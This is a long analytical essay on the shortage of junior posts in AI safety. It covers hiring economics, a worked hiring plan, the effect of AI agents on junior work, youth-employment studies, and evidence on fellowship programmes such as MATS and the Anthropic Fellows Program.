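Even an employer willing to take risks may have a financial reason to avoid novices. *Superstars and Mediocrities* (Terviö, 2009) describes a market where talent is revealed only on the job and then becomes public knowledge. Workers can't commit to staying, and novices can't afford to pay for the chance to prove themselves. Firms therefore bid too much for people with a known record and try out too few novices, which leaves too many mediocre veterans in the workforce.

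In this invented example, a known researcher produces work worth $105,000 a year. A novice has an even chance of producing work worth $140,000 or $60,000 a year, so $100,000 on average. After a year, everyone knows how much the novice produces, and the employer replaces any novice who did badly with a known researcher.

| Over five years | Known researcher | Novice first |
|---|---|---|
| First year | $105,000 | $100,000 |
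| Each later year, on average | $105,000 | $122,500 |
| Total | $525,000 | $590,000 |

Trying the novice is worth $65,000 more to the field than hiring the known researcher. But once the novice succeeds, other employers can bid for them, and their pay rises towards the full value of their work. The first employer gets a year of work worth $100,000 instead of $105,000, and little of the later gain, so it picks the known researcher even if supervision costs nothing. A novice could make up the difference by working for $5,000 less, but many are already living on a stipend.

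This is related to the problem of trained staff leaving for better pay, but here the first employer pays to discover a hire's ability and may not have taught them anything. Both problems affect nonprofits more than frontier labs.

Peeters, Szymanski and Terviö (2022), in *The Survival of Mediocre Superstars in the Labor Market*, looked for the effect among football managers, whose results are public. Using four decades of data, they estimated the ability that experienced managers had shown by the time a new club hired them. More than a fifth were worse than the average recent novice, and about 40% fell below the standard that would give the best workforce in the long run. Replacing that 40% with novices would have raised average ability by a modest 0.1 standard deviations. AI safety employers probably have less evidence of a candidate's ability than football clubs do, so they may make more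 mistakes of this kind, though no one has measured it.

In *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, Pallais (2014) tested what happens when someone other than the future employer pays for a worker's first trial. Pallais randomly selected 952 of 3,767 applicants on an online freelancing site and hired each for about ten hours of data entry. Some received only a coarse public rating and others a more detailed evaluation. Because selection was random, the applicants who were hired and those who weren't were alike beforehand, so Pallais could attribute later differences to the job and the feedback.

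Workers whom Pallais hired had substantially better employment afterwards than those left out, and more detailed feedback improved results further. Pallais estimated that, under plausible assumptions, the benefits to the market as a whole exceeded the cost of the experiment.

The idea that applies best to AI safety is that employers can undervalue people simply because nobody has tried them, and that a funder can fix this by paying for a trial and publishing the results. AI safety fellowships already pay for trials, but most of what mentors learn about a fellow stays with them and whoever asks. The structured evaluations described above would make much of that information more widely available.

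Pallais's effect probably wouldn't be the same size in AI safety. An employer can check ten hours of data entry in minutes, but it may take months of research to learn whether an idea was any good. Data-entry workers also need little supervision. If an AI safety team can supervise only five juniors, better information about applicants will change which five it chooses but won't let it take a sixth. It could still help the team choose people who need less of its time.

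### One junior post with 300 applicants

The plan below is for hiring a research engineer to run experiments on a project that someone senior has already chosen. It assumes that 15 of the 300 applicants would do the job well. The 15 and the numbers in the last column are invented to show how several imperfect steps can add up.

| Step | Candidates | Staff time for each | Total hours | Senior hours | Go forward | Of whom suitable |
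|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short form and one piece of past work | 300 | 5 minutes | 25 | 0 | 80 | 12 |
| Paid two-hour task | 80 | 15 minutes | 20 | 5 | 15 | 6 |
| Structured interview | 15 | 1 hour | 15 | 15 | 5 | 3 |
| Two reference calls | 5 | 1 hour | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Paid one-week trial | 3 | 6 hours | 18 | 18 | 1 | Probably 1 |
| **Total** | | | **83** | **43** | | |

Before reading any applications, the team writes down the three or four abilities the job needs and what good evidence of each would look like. The first reader then rejects only clear mismatches. Years of experience and the name of the university don't count at this step, but working code does, whether the candidate wrote it for a job, for a course or in their spare time.

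The two-hour task should resemble the job, for example by asking candidates to find out why an experiment gave an implausible result. Candidates may use AI tools and should say how, since they would use them in the job. At $40 an hour, paying all 80 candidates costs $6,400. In the interview, a senior asks each person why they made particular choices in the task and what they would try next. Someone who submitted work they don't understand will struggle to answer.

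Reference calls come late in the process because they take up referees' time as well as the team's. MATS likewise contacts referees only for selected candidates. The most useful questions are about specific events, such as the last time the candidate got stuck and how long they took to ask for help. Candidates without contacts in AI safety can name a manager or lecturer from another field, and the team should judge what that person describes, not how well known they are.

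For the one-week trial, each of the three finalists works on a small real problem, with about as much help as the job would provide. Anyone with a full-time job can spread the work over several evenings and weekends. The team would learn more from a four-week trial, but the senior hours would rise from 43 to 97. With one post to fill, it makes more sense to hire the best finalist and treat the first three months as the longer trial, with a decision date that both sides know from the start.

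The saved supervision time alone makes up for those 43 hours if the plan cuts the chance of a bad hire who stays six months by about 28 percentage points. Choosing at random from this pool would produce a bad hire 95% of the time, so the plan easily exceeds that reduction. An employer with 40 suitable applicants and a trusted recommendation for one of them could skip several steps.

Two small additions would improve the next round. The team could give the paid task to five randomly chosen applicants rejected at the first step, without telling the markers which they are. This would take $400 and just over an hour of marking, and after a few rounds it would show whether the first step rejects good people. The team could also give the two unsuccessful finalists a written evaluation to show other employers. In the example, one of those two could do the job well, and so could 13 people rejected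 earlier.

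## How AI agents change the case for hiring a junior

The research engineer in that plan would run experiments on a project someone senior had already chosen. AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little help, now do much of this work. They write the code, run it, fix errors and summarise the results. A team short of senior time could therefore spend its supervision hours directing agents instead of guiding a beginner.

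### Spending a senior hour on an agent or a junior

Employers have often hired juniors to write code and run experiments. If agents do that work, people still have to decide which experiments are worth running and whether to believe the results, and most juniors haven't had time to develop that judgement. A senior researcher may then get more research done by spending an hour directing an agent than by spending it supervising a junior.

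Agents weaken the case for hiring a junior only if they help seniors proportionally more than juniors. As calculated earlier, a junior who needs six hours of a senior's 40-hour week must add more than 15% of a senior's output to be worth the time. Suppose the junior adds 30%. If agents double the senior's output and leave the junior's unchanged, the junior adds only 15% of what the senior can now produce, and the team breaks even. If agents double both outputs, the case for hiring is as strong as before.

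The case for hiring a junior depends largely on who can check an agent's work. In the invented example below, a senior has six hours a week for a project, and agents can run as many experiments as people can check. A senior working alone with agents spends an hour setting up and checking each experiment. A junior could do part of that work, but would need two of the senior's six hours for general guidance.

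| Who works with the agents | Senior hours guiding the junior | Senior hours per experiment | Experiments finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior alone | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Junior who catches most errors | 2 | ½ | 8 |
| Junior who catches few errors | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Junior whose mistakes need repair | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Leaving salary aside, the junior is worth having if the share of the work they take over on each experiment is larger than the share of the senior's hours they use. Here, guidance uses a third of the senior's hours. It would use two-thirds in the first weeks, when it might take four hours, and a sixth once it falls to one hour. A junior who isn't worth having in the first month could therefore be worth having by the sixth.

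A team that already has a junior could find out in a month or two whether having the junior direct agents saves the senior time. For each new experiment, it could toss a coin to decide which of them directs the agents, then log how much time the senior spends before the team trusts the result. When hiring, it could give candidates an agent's finished experiment with a few planted errors and count how many they find, since this is closer to the job than writing the code from scratch.

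### What employers expected in late 2025

In the late-2025 interviews, some teams at frontier labs told MATS that AI had "completely changed" how they worked within three years. They were moving towards agents that build entire software features by themselves. Interviewees found senior engineers far more effective with these tools than junior ones. Seniors noticed and corrected badly designed AI-generated code, while juniors often accepted it and built "spaghetti code", software so tangled that someone had to rewrite it (last row of the table above).

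These are managers' impressions of engineering work. Bad design does the most harm in a large codebase that many people will use for years, and it matters less in an experiment that a researcher runs once, as long as the result is correct.

Interviewees expected demand for juniors who do technical work to fall within two to five years (late 2027 to late 2030). They thought research taste, strategic judgement, dealing with people and coordinating AI systems would become more important. For the same reason, most of the technical organisations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years. Replying to a comment on the report, MATS added that labs still wanted iterators but were starting to look for ones with extreme research taste, or for people who are part iterator and part connector.

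A type of researcher can become more valuable without employers creating more jobs for it. The 2024 interviewees wanted about 50 iterators for every one or two connectors. If agents halved the need for iterators, connectors' share of staff would almost double even if no one hired another connector. The reader MATS was answering had raised a similar worry, that the predicted jobs for connectors and amplifiers might never appear. A junior who prepares to be a connector because of this forecast therefore runs a real risk of not finding a job as one.

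None of the deadlines has arrived yet. The shortage of adverts open to beginners in June 2026 fits the forecast, but a single day's count can't show a decline. Labs were also asking for experienced iterators in early 2024, when agents could do much less. Repeating the count every June with the same rules would be an easy way to test the forecast.

### The Anthropic Residency

The most direct support in 2026 comes from Anthropic's recruiting for its Residency, a paid research placement of six weeks, three months or six months. The company invited professors in quantitative subjects, technical founders and staff-level engineers to apply by 22 November. Residents are paid at an annual rate of $350,000 to $500,000. They need no background in machine learning, but they should have led ambitious technical work and want to move into AI safety full-time.

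Anthropic's reason closely matches what the interviewees predicted. It argues that, as models improve, success in AI research increasingly depends on setting an agenda and knowing which questions are worth the effort. Many people who have led quantitative work elsewhere can already do this, so Anthropic plans to teach them about current AI through study time, talks and a mentor.

A second advert, Anthropic's *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow*, applies similar reasoning to philosophy, cognitive science, economics, policy and law. The fellowship pays $100,000 to $167,000 for four months and calls for the kind of judgement that experts take years to build. However, people still finishing a PhD can apply. Much of the work is testing and improving how Anthropic's model Claude reasons in the fellow's field, so this is only partly a safety post.

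Anthropic was recruiting from other fields before agents could do much of a junior's work, which weakens the link between such hiring and automation. Its *Resident* advert, online by 2024, offered six- to twelve-month placements to people who wanted to move into machine learning. According to Anthropic's *Shape how AI meets the world*, about half of its technical staff had no previous experience in machine learning. The newer round differs mainly in that it is aimed at people who have already led major work.

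Anthropic also still takes less experienced people. It reports that more than 200 have taken part in its Fellows Program since early 2025, and applicants need no publications or machine-learning experience, according to *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (Rumage, 2026). That stipend comes to about $200,000 a year, so residents earn roughly 1.75 to 2.5 times as much. Anthropic says it created the Residency partly because the fellows' success showed how quickly new researchers can contribute.

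The Residency also requires supervision. Residents get regular one-to-one guidance on problems that Anthropic's researchers have outlined, so people recruited for their ability to set agendas start by working on someone else's. A small nonprofit that copied the scheme would need both money and mentors with spare time.

### How agents could help a junior

Agents also remove some of the obstacles that made juniors hard to employ. The earlier table includes a PhD student who can choose research questions but needs help with the codebase, and a software engineer with the opposite problem. Agents can give the student much of that help, while the engineer still depends on a senior to choose the questions. The student may therefore now need less supervision than the engineer, even though many employers would count the engineer as more experienced. This applies more to short experiments than to software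 that a lab will maintain, because the student is weak at spotting badly written code.

Juniors can also take questions about error messages, statistical methods or unfamiliar papers to an agent instead of waiting for a supervisor. If this cut the senior time each junior needs from six hours a week to four, the team in the earlier example could take eight juniors instead of five. But a beginner who can't recognise a wrong answer may build on it for a week, leaving the senior with a larger problem to fix. The saving is probably largest when the junior can check the answer alone, for example by seeing whether a program now runs.

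AI agents also let juniors produce visible work sooner, which helps those who have had little time to build a record, but every other applicant can do the same. A working program and a tidy write-up used to show that someone could code and finish a project, but they are weaker evidence if an agent did most of the work. On MATS's research-taste test, the applicants MATS flagged for misusing AI scored as well as the best, which suggests that this is already a problem. Employers will have more reason to question candidates about their choices or watch them work.

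AI agents most weaken the case for hiring a junior who can only carry out instructions. They may strengthen the case for one who is good at deciding what to test and noticing when a result looks wrong, even if that person codes slowly.

### Young workers in the wider economy

Several large studies have looked at whether employers are hiring fewer young people in jobs that AI can affect. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used US payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They sorted occupations into fifths by exposure, an estimate of how far language models could take over or speed up each occupation's tasks.

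Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, up from a 15% gap in the July 2025 data. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%. The decline came mostly from employers hiring fewer young people, not from more of them leaving or being dismissed. The losses were concentrated where people use AI to replace tasks, while employment was flat or rising where it mainly assists workers.

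Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they control for occupations' education levels, exposed and unexposed jobs were already diverging somewhat before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller effect. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, so a slump in technology hiring can't be the whole explanation.

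French data show a similar pattern in hiring. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI, while firms that use AI intensively had much the same total employment as other firms. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* gives the figures for people aged 21 to 29 from November 2022 to March 2026.

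| Permanent contracts, ages 21–29 | Most exposed occupations | Least exposed occupations |
|---|---|---|
| New hires | −28% | −7.5% |
| Contracts ending | −23% | −6% |

A group of exposed jobs that began with 100 hires and 100 departures a year would now have 72 hires and 77 departures. The net loss would be only five people a year, even with 28 fewer hires. Some of the fall in hiring could reflect fewer people leaving, but graduates looking for a first job would still find fewer openings.

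The Canadian evidence is more mixed. In *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), Mehdi and Frenette of Statistics Canada found that employment generally grew up to December 2025, regardless of how exposed an occupation was to AI. Academica's *StatCan analysis examines impact of generative AI on workforce* adds that growth was weaker among 15- to 29-year-olds than among people aged 30 to 49. A later Statistics Canada study of hiring, covered in MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*, found that youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that AI was mostly not the cause.

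The Bank of Canada found that workers in occupations highly exposed to AI had more trouble finding jobs than other workers, but were about as likely to lose or leave one. The Logic reports that the gap in job-finding rates between the most and least exposed workers grew from 2.2 percentage points in 2015–19 to 13.9 in 2025. The Bank's researchers cautioned that AI might not be the only cause.

Together, the American and French studies make it fairly likely that AI has reduced hiring of young people in exposed jobs, but they don't make it fairly likely that AI accounts for the full gap in either country. The evidence from Canada gives good reason to doubt that the effect is the same everywhere.

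### Applying these studies to AI safety

AI safety research involves a lot of coding, so much of it would probably count as exposed by these measures. But the American sample covers only full-time workers on a payroll and includes few firms with under ten employees, so it would miss many small nonprofits and probably most people who live on fellowship stipends.

Demand for the work is also different. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that higher productivity can raise or lower employment, depending partly on how much more customers buy. A company with a fixed number of customer calls may need fewer people once AI answers half of them. Safety teams told MATS in 2024 that they had long backlogs of experiments, and donors want as much good research as their money can buy. If agents make experiments cheaper, a team may run more of them and keep its juniors. The field also has more to test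 as new AI systems come out.

Growth can hide a fall in the junior share. Suppose juniors make up 30 of the 100 people in a growing part of the field. If that part grows by 25% in a year, Kidd's estimate for the whole field, and the junior share drops to 24%, there are still 30 juniors. Applicants would see as many jobs as before, but they would face more competition if applications keep rising.

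A nonprofit with a fixed grant may have to choose between a junior's salary and a larger computing budget, and AI agents make the larger computing budget more attractive. If a fellowship funder pays the junior, the nonprofit doesn't have to make that choice, but it still has to find time to supervise them.

The finding most likely to carry over is that employers adjust by not hiring. In a field this small, that would be almost invisible, because a team of eight that decides agents can do a ninth person's work lays nobody off and posts no advert. Reduced junior hiring in other industries could also affect AI safety, because graduates who can't find a first software job may apply to fellowships instead. That would add juniors to the applicant pool without adding posts.

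### Where future seniors would come from

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, which people can write down and teach in a course, more easily than tacit knowledge, which comes from experience. Employers would then want more tacit knowledge while offering fewer of the jobs in which people gain it. Signal49 Research's *Is AI Taking Away Your First Job?* calls entry-level jobs the first rung of the career ladder and asks what would replace them as a way to start a career.

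The effect on supervision would build slowly. Suppose the field has 100 supervisors, a fifth of them leave every three years, and employers train nobody to replace them. The field would have 80 supervisors after three years, 64 after six and 51 after nine. If half of juniors eventually become supervisors, as in the earlier growth model, the field would have to train 40 juniors every three years to stay at 100. That is only two juniors for every five supervisors, so keeping the number of supervisors steady is much easier than increasing it.

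Each employer has a reason to let others train juniors, because a trained junior can leave for better pay, while a team can keep using agents for as long as it pays for them. Employers who save time by using agents instead of training juniors will later compete for the same few experienced people.

Hiring senior people from outside AI safety, as Anthropic is doing, could fill the gap for some years. At most a few thousand people work on existential risks from AI, and the world has far more professors and staff-level engineers than that. But other industries had to train those professors and engineers first. If software companies have been hiring fewer 22- to 25-year-olds since 2022, there will be fewer engineers with six years' experience by the end of the decade, and safety employers will have to compete for them with much richer companies.

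Juniors who do get hired also need to learn judgement while agents do most of the routine work. Agents could speed this up, because someone who sees the results of ten experiments a month gets more practice at interpreting them than someone who sees two. But agents could also let a junior approve ten results without understanding any. A supervisor can guard against that by asking the junior to write down a prediction before each run and occasionally do an experiment by hand. Both take time, so a team under pressure to publish will be tempted to skip them.

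The value of training juniors now depends on what agents can do when those juniors are ready to supervise, perhaps three years from now. If agents can choose good research questions and judge the answers by then, the field will need fewer new seniors, and some of the training will have been unnecessary. If they can't, and the field has stopped training juniors, it will have plenty of experiments and too few people able to interpret them. Training too few juniors seems the worse mistake, especially in AI safety. Researchers there may be using agents to study similar systems, so a team that can't check the agents' work would have to trust the kind of system it is testing.

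## Using fellowships to turn applicants into hires

An employer that trains a junior pays the whole cost and may then lose the person to a richer rival. A fellowship spreads that cost, since donors usually pay the stipend and mentors from many organisations each give a few hours. Employers can also look at what fellows produced before offering them jobs.

### Who pays for the training and testing

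A 12-week trial for a junior, with six hours of supervision a week, would take 72 hours of senior staff time. The employer would also pay for the junior's salary and computing. If half of the juniors turn out well, finding one good hire would take two trials on average, or 144 hours of senior staff time.

In a fellowship, a research manager can do some of the coaching. If a mentor spends two hours a week on each fellow, that comes to 24 hours per fellow over 12 weeks. A MATS cohort has about 120 fellows and 100 mentors, so each mentor would give an average of 2.4 hours a week. Employers supervising the same 120 people for six hours a week each would need 90 senior staff who could spare eight hours a week. The fellowship also ends on a fixed date, so a mentor who isn't impressed doesn't have to dismiss anyone.

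Mentors' employers still give up those hours, which can only be cut so far. In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes and found that the less valuable mentors mostly had very little time for their fellows or little mentoring experience. Of the 72 respondents, 82% said their peers were the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value, and 72% said the same of mentorship. Peers don't take up senior staff's time, and a team that hires only one junior can't provide them.

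Donors paid at least $27,000 for each MATS fellow in summer 2026, counting only the stipend and computing. For autumn, MATS cut the programme to ten weeks and offered each fellow $5,000 in stipend and $8,000 in computing a month, or about $30,000 in total. Computing's share of the total rose from 44% to about 62%, which may reflect the growing use of AI agents in research.

Fellows also give up other work to take part. MATS asks for 40 hours a week and allows 20 only in exceptional cases. In the 2024 survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. A funder could save money by not offering one, but it would probably lose many of the other 70%, starting with people who have rent to pay or children to support.

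### From 2,203 applicants to 126 offers

For summer 2026, MATS reviewed applications centrally for the first time, instead of leaving each mentor's group to review its own. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the results.

| Stage | People | Share of all applicants | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% | |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% | 90.4% |
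| Reached mentors | 804 | 36.5% | 40.4% |
| Invited to a work test or interview | 519 | 23.6% | 64.6% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor or group | 189 | 8.6% | 36.4% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% | 66.7% |

A language model first rejected applicants who clearly fell below a minimum standard, and language models then scored the rest against written criteria. On the empirical track, which covers experimental research, research skills made up 50% of the score, technical execution 35% and soft skills 15%. MATS says roughly 600 people reached mentors, which fits the empirical track alone (638) better than the whole intake.

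MATS relied on AI more than most programmes seem willing to. An April 2026 review of hiring in the field found that programme staff were usually very sceptical of letting AI systems review CVs, except sometimes to reject obvious mismatches. At MATS, the scoring stage removed 1,187 people before any mentor saw their applications. Reading those applications at ten minutes each would have taken mentors almost 200 hours.

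The scoring also favoured people who had already worked on similar problems. MATS multiplied the research-skills score by 1 if an applicant's experience directly matched the projects they wanted, by 0.85 if it was adjacent and by 0.6 if it was distant. An excellent physicist could therefore lose 40% of their research score. This weighting makes sense for a mentor with two hours a week, but it works against the field's aim of bringing in experienced outsiders.

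Mentors were stricter than the scoring, ranking only 24% of the people who reached them, although MATS's commentary gives the share as about 30%. The empirical track had the highest offer rate, at 6.4%, followed by technical governance (5.4%), theory (5.2%), policy and strategy (3.8%) and compute infrastructure (2.2%). Applicants could choose several tracks, so some offers appear under more than one.

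Applicants spend many hours on all this testing. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), one unsuccessful applicant to the previous cohort counted 22 hours: four on the general form, 13 on applications to particular mentors, two on the coding test and three on a work test. The summer form was shorter. If everyone spent two hours on it, those who reached mentors spent another eight, and those invited to a test or interview spent five more, the total would be about 13,400 hours, or 107 per offer, mostly spent by people who didn't get in. Applicants can reuse some of this work, since other fellowships ask similar questions.

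### Pivotal and the frontier labs' fellowships

Pivotal, a nine-week fellowship in London, typically accepts about 3% of applicants, which implies roughly 800 applications for a cohort of around 25. Fellows meet an external mentor and a research manager every week. In the last cohort, about 90% of those who applied for an extension of up to six months got one.

Pivotal's lower acceptance rate doesn't mean it is harder for any particular person to get into than MATS, because the two programmes have different applicants. Low rates can also make the whole field look harder to enter than it is. If the same 1,000 people apply to four fellowships with 50 places each, each programme accepts 5% of them, but 20% can get a place somewhere.

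More than 200 people have taken part in Anthropic's four-month fellowship. Over 65% of them have published work from it, and over 35% of fellows from past cohorts joined the company full-time to work on safety. The second figure shows that a fellowship can be a substantial hiring route when the organisation running it has money and vacancies. It doesn't measure how much the training helped, because Anthropic chose the fellows itself and might have hired some of them anyway.

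Hiring through fellowships is expensive. Each Anthropic fellow gets about $15,000 a month in computing and a stipend of about $66,000 over four months. That comes to roughly $125,000 per fellow, or up to $360,000 for each one who joins the company, before counting mentors' time. Anthropic also gets the research, and it can outbid most other employers for the fellows it wants to keep.

OpenAI (2026) announced a similar pilot, the OpenAI Safety Fellowship, which began on 14 September 2026 and runs until 5 February 2027. Fellows get a stipend, computing resources and a mentor, and must produce substantial work, such as a paper or a dataset. It is too early to know how many will get jobs. Fellows have no access to OpenAI's internal systems, so mentors can judge their research but will learn less about how well they would work in the company's codebase.

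### How many fellows stay in the field

The broadest evidence on what fellows do next comes from Christopher Clay's collection of 647 profiles from nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS, 118 from GovAI and 84 from ERA. Clay estimated that about 80% of alumni were still working in AI safety, mostly at nonprofits. Clay warned that the estimate was made quickly, partly with AI tools, and relied on subjective judgement without a formal definition of working in AI safety.

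A larger problem is that Clay could find only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, which Clay estimates is a third to a half of all alumni. The 218 MATS profiles cover about half of the 446 fellows MATS has supported. People who left for unrelated jobs have less reason to mention a fellowship, so the missing alumni have probably done worse by this measure. But some senior researchers may leave it off to avoid unsolicited messages, so the missing alumni could also have done better.

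The true share of alumni still in the field is the average of 80% for alumni in the data and the corresponding share for missing alumni, weighted by the size of each group.

| Share of missing alumni still in the field | If Clay found half of all alumni | If Clay found a third |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 60% | 70% | 67% |
| 40% | 60% | 53% |
| 20% | 50% | 40% |
| None | 40% | 27% |

If 40% to 70% of the missing alumni are still in the field, which seems a reasonable guess, the true figure is between 53% and 75%. MATS's claim of about 80% somewhat supports a higher number, at least for MATS. It has a full list of its fellows and can look up those who don't advertise that they took part. But MATS has an interest in the result, and less prestigious programmes may do worse.

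Alumni can also stay in the field without having a job in it. In the 2024 survey, 78% of respondents were doing alignment research or similar work, 49% in a job or internship and 29% as independent researchers. Only 46% of alumni answered, so if none of the others had a job or internship in the field, the share with one would be about 23% of all alumni.

The 2025 survey in *Where do MATS alumni go?* doesn't provide usable employment figures. The range mentioned earlier, 50% to 80% or more at AI safety organisations, comes from its commentary, but the table gives 83% to 100%. The table also lists all 18 respondents from the latest cohort as working at frontier labs, which is hard to believe. MATS probably miscoded the answers.

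None of these sources shows what fellows would have done without a fellowship. MATS could learn more by tracking the 63 people on its summer 2026 waiting list. Mentors liked them enough to rank them, so they should resemble the 126 who got offers more closely than other applicants do. If 75% of the fellows and 60% of the waitlisted people who never got a place were working in the field a year later, the fellowship probably helped. A gap of less than about 14 percentage points could easily be chance with groups this small, so MATS would do better to combine several cohorts. It would also need to record who found a place at another fellowship.

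### Graduates and junior openings

The April 2026 review forecast that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish technical research fellowships that year. The total probably includes part-time programmes, since MATS takes only about 120 people at a time. The total may keep rising because MATS is moving from two cohorts a year to three, which would raise its intake from about 240 fellows a year to 360 if cohorts stay the same size.

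Nobody has counted a full year's junior openings, but two sources allow a rough estimate. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* lists an average of about 1,220 adverts a year, and roughly 520 of them ask for research skills. The table applies three possible junior shares to these figures: 6%, from the one-day count in *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026); 25%, which is an invented figure; and 54%, the upper limit worked out earlier, which counts every post with an unclear level as junior.

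| Share of adverts open to juniors | Junior adverts a year | Of which research | Graduates per junior advert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 73 | 31 | 27 |
| 25% | 305 | 130 | 7 |
| 54% | 659 | 281 | 3 |

The last column uses the lower forecast of 2,000 graduates. Even if every advert on the board led to one graduate being hired, including the adverts for security engineers and chief executives, 780 graduates would be left without a job from the board. The real job market is less harsh than this comparison, because one advert can lead to several hires, mentors hire fellows privately, and some graduates go back to a PhD, return to an old job or start an organisation.

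The size of the field gives another check. If 3,000 people work in it and their number grows by 25% a year, it adds 750 jobs a year, plus replacements for anyone who leaves. But if 80% of 2,000 graduates stayed, they would need 1,600 jobs. Growth of 25% would create that many only if the field already had 6,400 people, which is well above most readings of "a few thousand". So either the field is larger or growing faster than people think, or far fewer than 80% of all fellowship graduates find lasting work in it. The second seems more likely, because Clay's nine programmes are mostly the more advanced ones.

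Fellowships therefore postpone much of the gap. People whom employers would have turned away at 22 get a funded summer of research, and many of them then have a better CV but face the same shortage of jobs.

Fellowships close part of the gap between student applicants and the experienced hires employers want. A fellow who has learned to run experiments and write up results should need less supervision in a first job. Extensions help more, since a 12-week programme followed by 12 more months gives someone about 15 months of research experience. Mentors also learn whom they would want to hire. This is most useful to an employer that has a vacancy and can't tell which junior applicant to choose.

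Funders could put some of the same money into first jobs. Twenty fellowship places at $27,000 each cost $540,000 and provide about 55 months of supervised research. At hypothetical salaries of $100,000 for a junior and $140,000 for a research manager, the same sum would employ four juniors and a manager to coach them for a year, providing 48 months of supervised research. Fewer people would get a chance, but each would finish with a year's experience on a team. While graduates outnumber junior openings by this much, funding jobs looks better for at least part of the budget.

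### Empty places and near misses

According to the April review, many technical fellowships and at least a few governance programmes tended to accept fewer people than they had room for, despite thousands of rejections. One explanation is that too few applicants meet the standard. Another is that a place usually depends on a particular mentor, who may want someone with unusual skills and would rather take nobody than spend the summer with a poor match. Applicants with several offers can also turn one down too late for the programme to replace them.

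Other programmes run out of places. MATS waitlisted 63 applicants, enough to make its cohort 50% larger or to fill two and a half cohorts at Pivotal. The number of places depends partly on mentors' time and partly on trust in prospective mentors, given that MATS rejects most people who apply to mentor. Research managers are also scarce, and Pivotal was recruiting them while it advertised for fellows.

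A full programme could refer its strongest rejected applicants to one with empty places. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, updated in September 2026, distinguishes these near misses from people who need more training, people on the wrong track and people who are unlikely ever to be a good fit. It draws on rejection letters from more than 20 organisations. Almost all of these organisations advised people to reapply, and almost half recommended BlueDot, which doesn't help a near miss who has already taken its course.

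Some programmes do better. ML4Good, which runs short training courses, has seven versions of its letter for different kinds of applicant and invites overqualified people to apply as teachers. The Horizon Accelerator invites its strongest rejected applicants to an all-expenses-paid workshop in Washington and adds them to lists of promising candidates.

*Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety* proposes that fellowships write letters of recommendation for good applicants they can't take. Another programme could then skip part of its own review, which would save staff time and spare applicants another round of tests. This would work only if large programmes such as MATS, Astra and Anthropic's took part. Programmes might also distrust each other's judgement, and an application tailored to one fellowship may make the applicant look like a worse match for another. A small trial would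 settle much of this. MATS could ask waitlisted applicants for permission to share their work tests, and two or three other programmes could record how many of these applicants they accepted and how those fellows did.

### People who do a second fellowship

Of the 647 people in Clay's data, 72 (11.1%) did another fellowship afterwards and 80 (12.4%) had done one before. Clay thought this didn't seem very efficient. Every repeat fellowship uses a stipend and a mentor's time that could have gone to a newcomer. At worst, these repeats are the fellowship hopping described earlier. At MATS's summer 2026 rates, 72 repeats would cost about $1.9 million in stipends and computing.

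Several readers disagreed. One had found that about 10% of each MATS cohort had done MATS before, and compared repeat fellowships to undergraduates taking several internships at different companies. Another pointed out that changing careers might take some people three months and others six, so a second fellowship could be the right amount of support. A third wondered whether some people came back mainly for the money, in which case a grant would suit them better and leave the mentor free for someone else.

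The differences between programmes support the internship view to some extent.

| Fellowship | Did another fellowship before | Did another afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| ERA | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| GovAI | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| MATS | 15.1% | 6.9% |

ERA fellows were about twice as likely to do another fellowship afterwards as to have done one before. The reverse was true of MATS fellows, as one would expect if people were moving up to more demanding programmes. MATS's long extensions may also explain why few MATS fellows did another fellowship, because a fellow who can stay for another year with the same mentor has little reason to apply elsewhere.

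The internship comparison is imperfect because undergraduates stop doing internships when they graduate, and most employers in other industries have graduate jobs. AI safety has few such jobs, so people may do a second fellowship either to advance or because they are waiting for a post. Clay's figures don't separate the two, and they probably undercount repeat fellowships, since people tend to leave less prestigious programmes off their profiles and recent fellows haven't had time to do a second one.

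Repeat fellowships are too rare to explain why newcomers find it so hard to get in. If 12.4% of places go to people who have already done a fellowship, banning repeats would raise newcomers' share from 87.6% to 100%, an increase of about 14%, but it would turn away people who are close to being employable. A programme could instead ask returning applicants what they expect to learn that their first fellowship didn't teach them, and whether they have applied for jobs. Someone who was rejected for a job because they lacked a particular skill has a good case for a second fellowship, while someone who already has the skills probably needs an introduction to an employer.

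## Planning an early career around the shortage of junior posts

A junior candidate who can't find a post in AI safety can apply again, take another fellowship, get experience elsewhere or give up on the field. The best choice depends on how likely the next application is to succeed and how much they would gain by spending the time on something else.

### How the shortage delays careers

Repeated applications are the easiest effect to measure. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 26% of summer 2026 applicants had applied to an earlier cohort. Some people also take several short posts. In *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, Clay found that 21.5% of fellowship alumni had done at least one other fellowship, a figure that excludes short grants and voluntary work.

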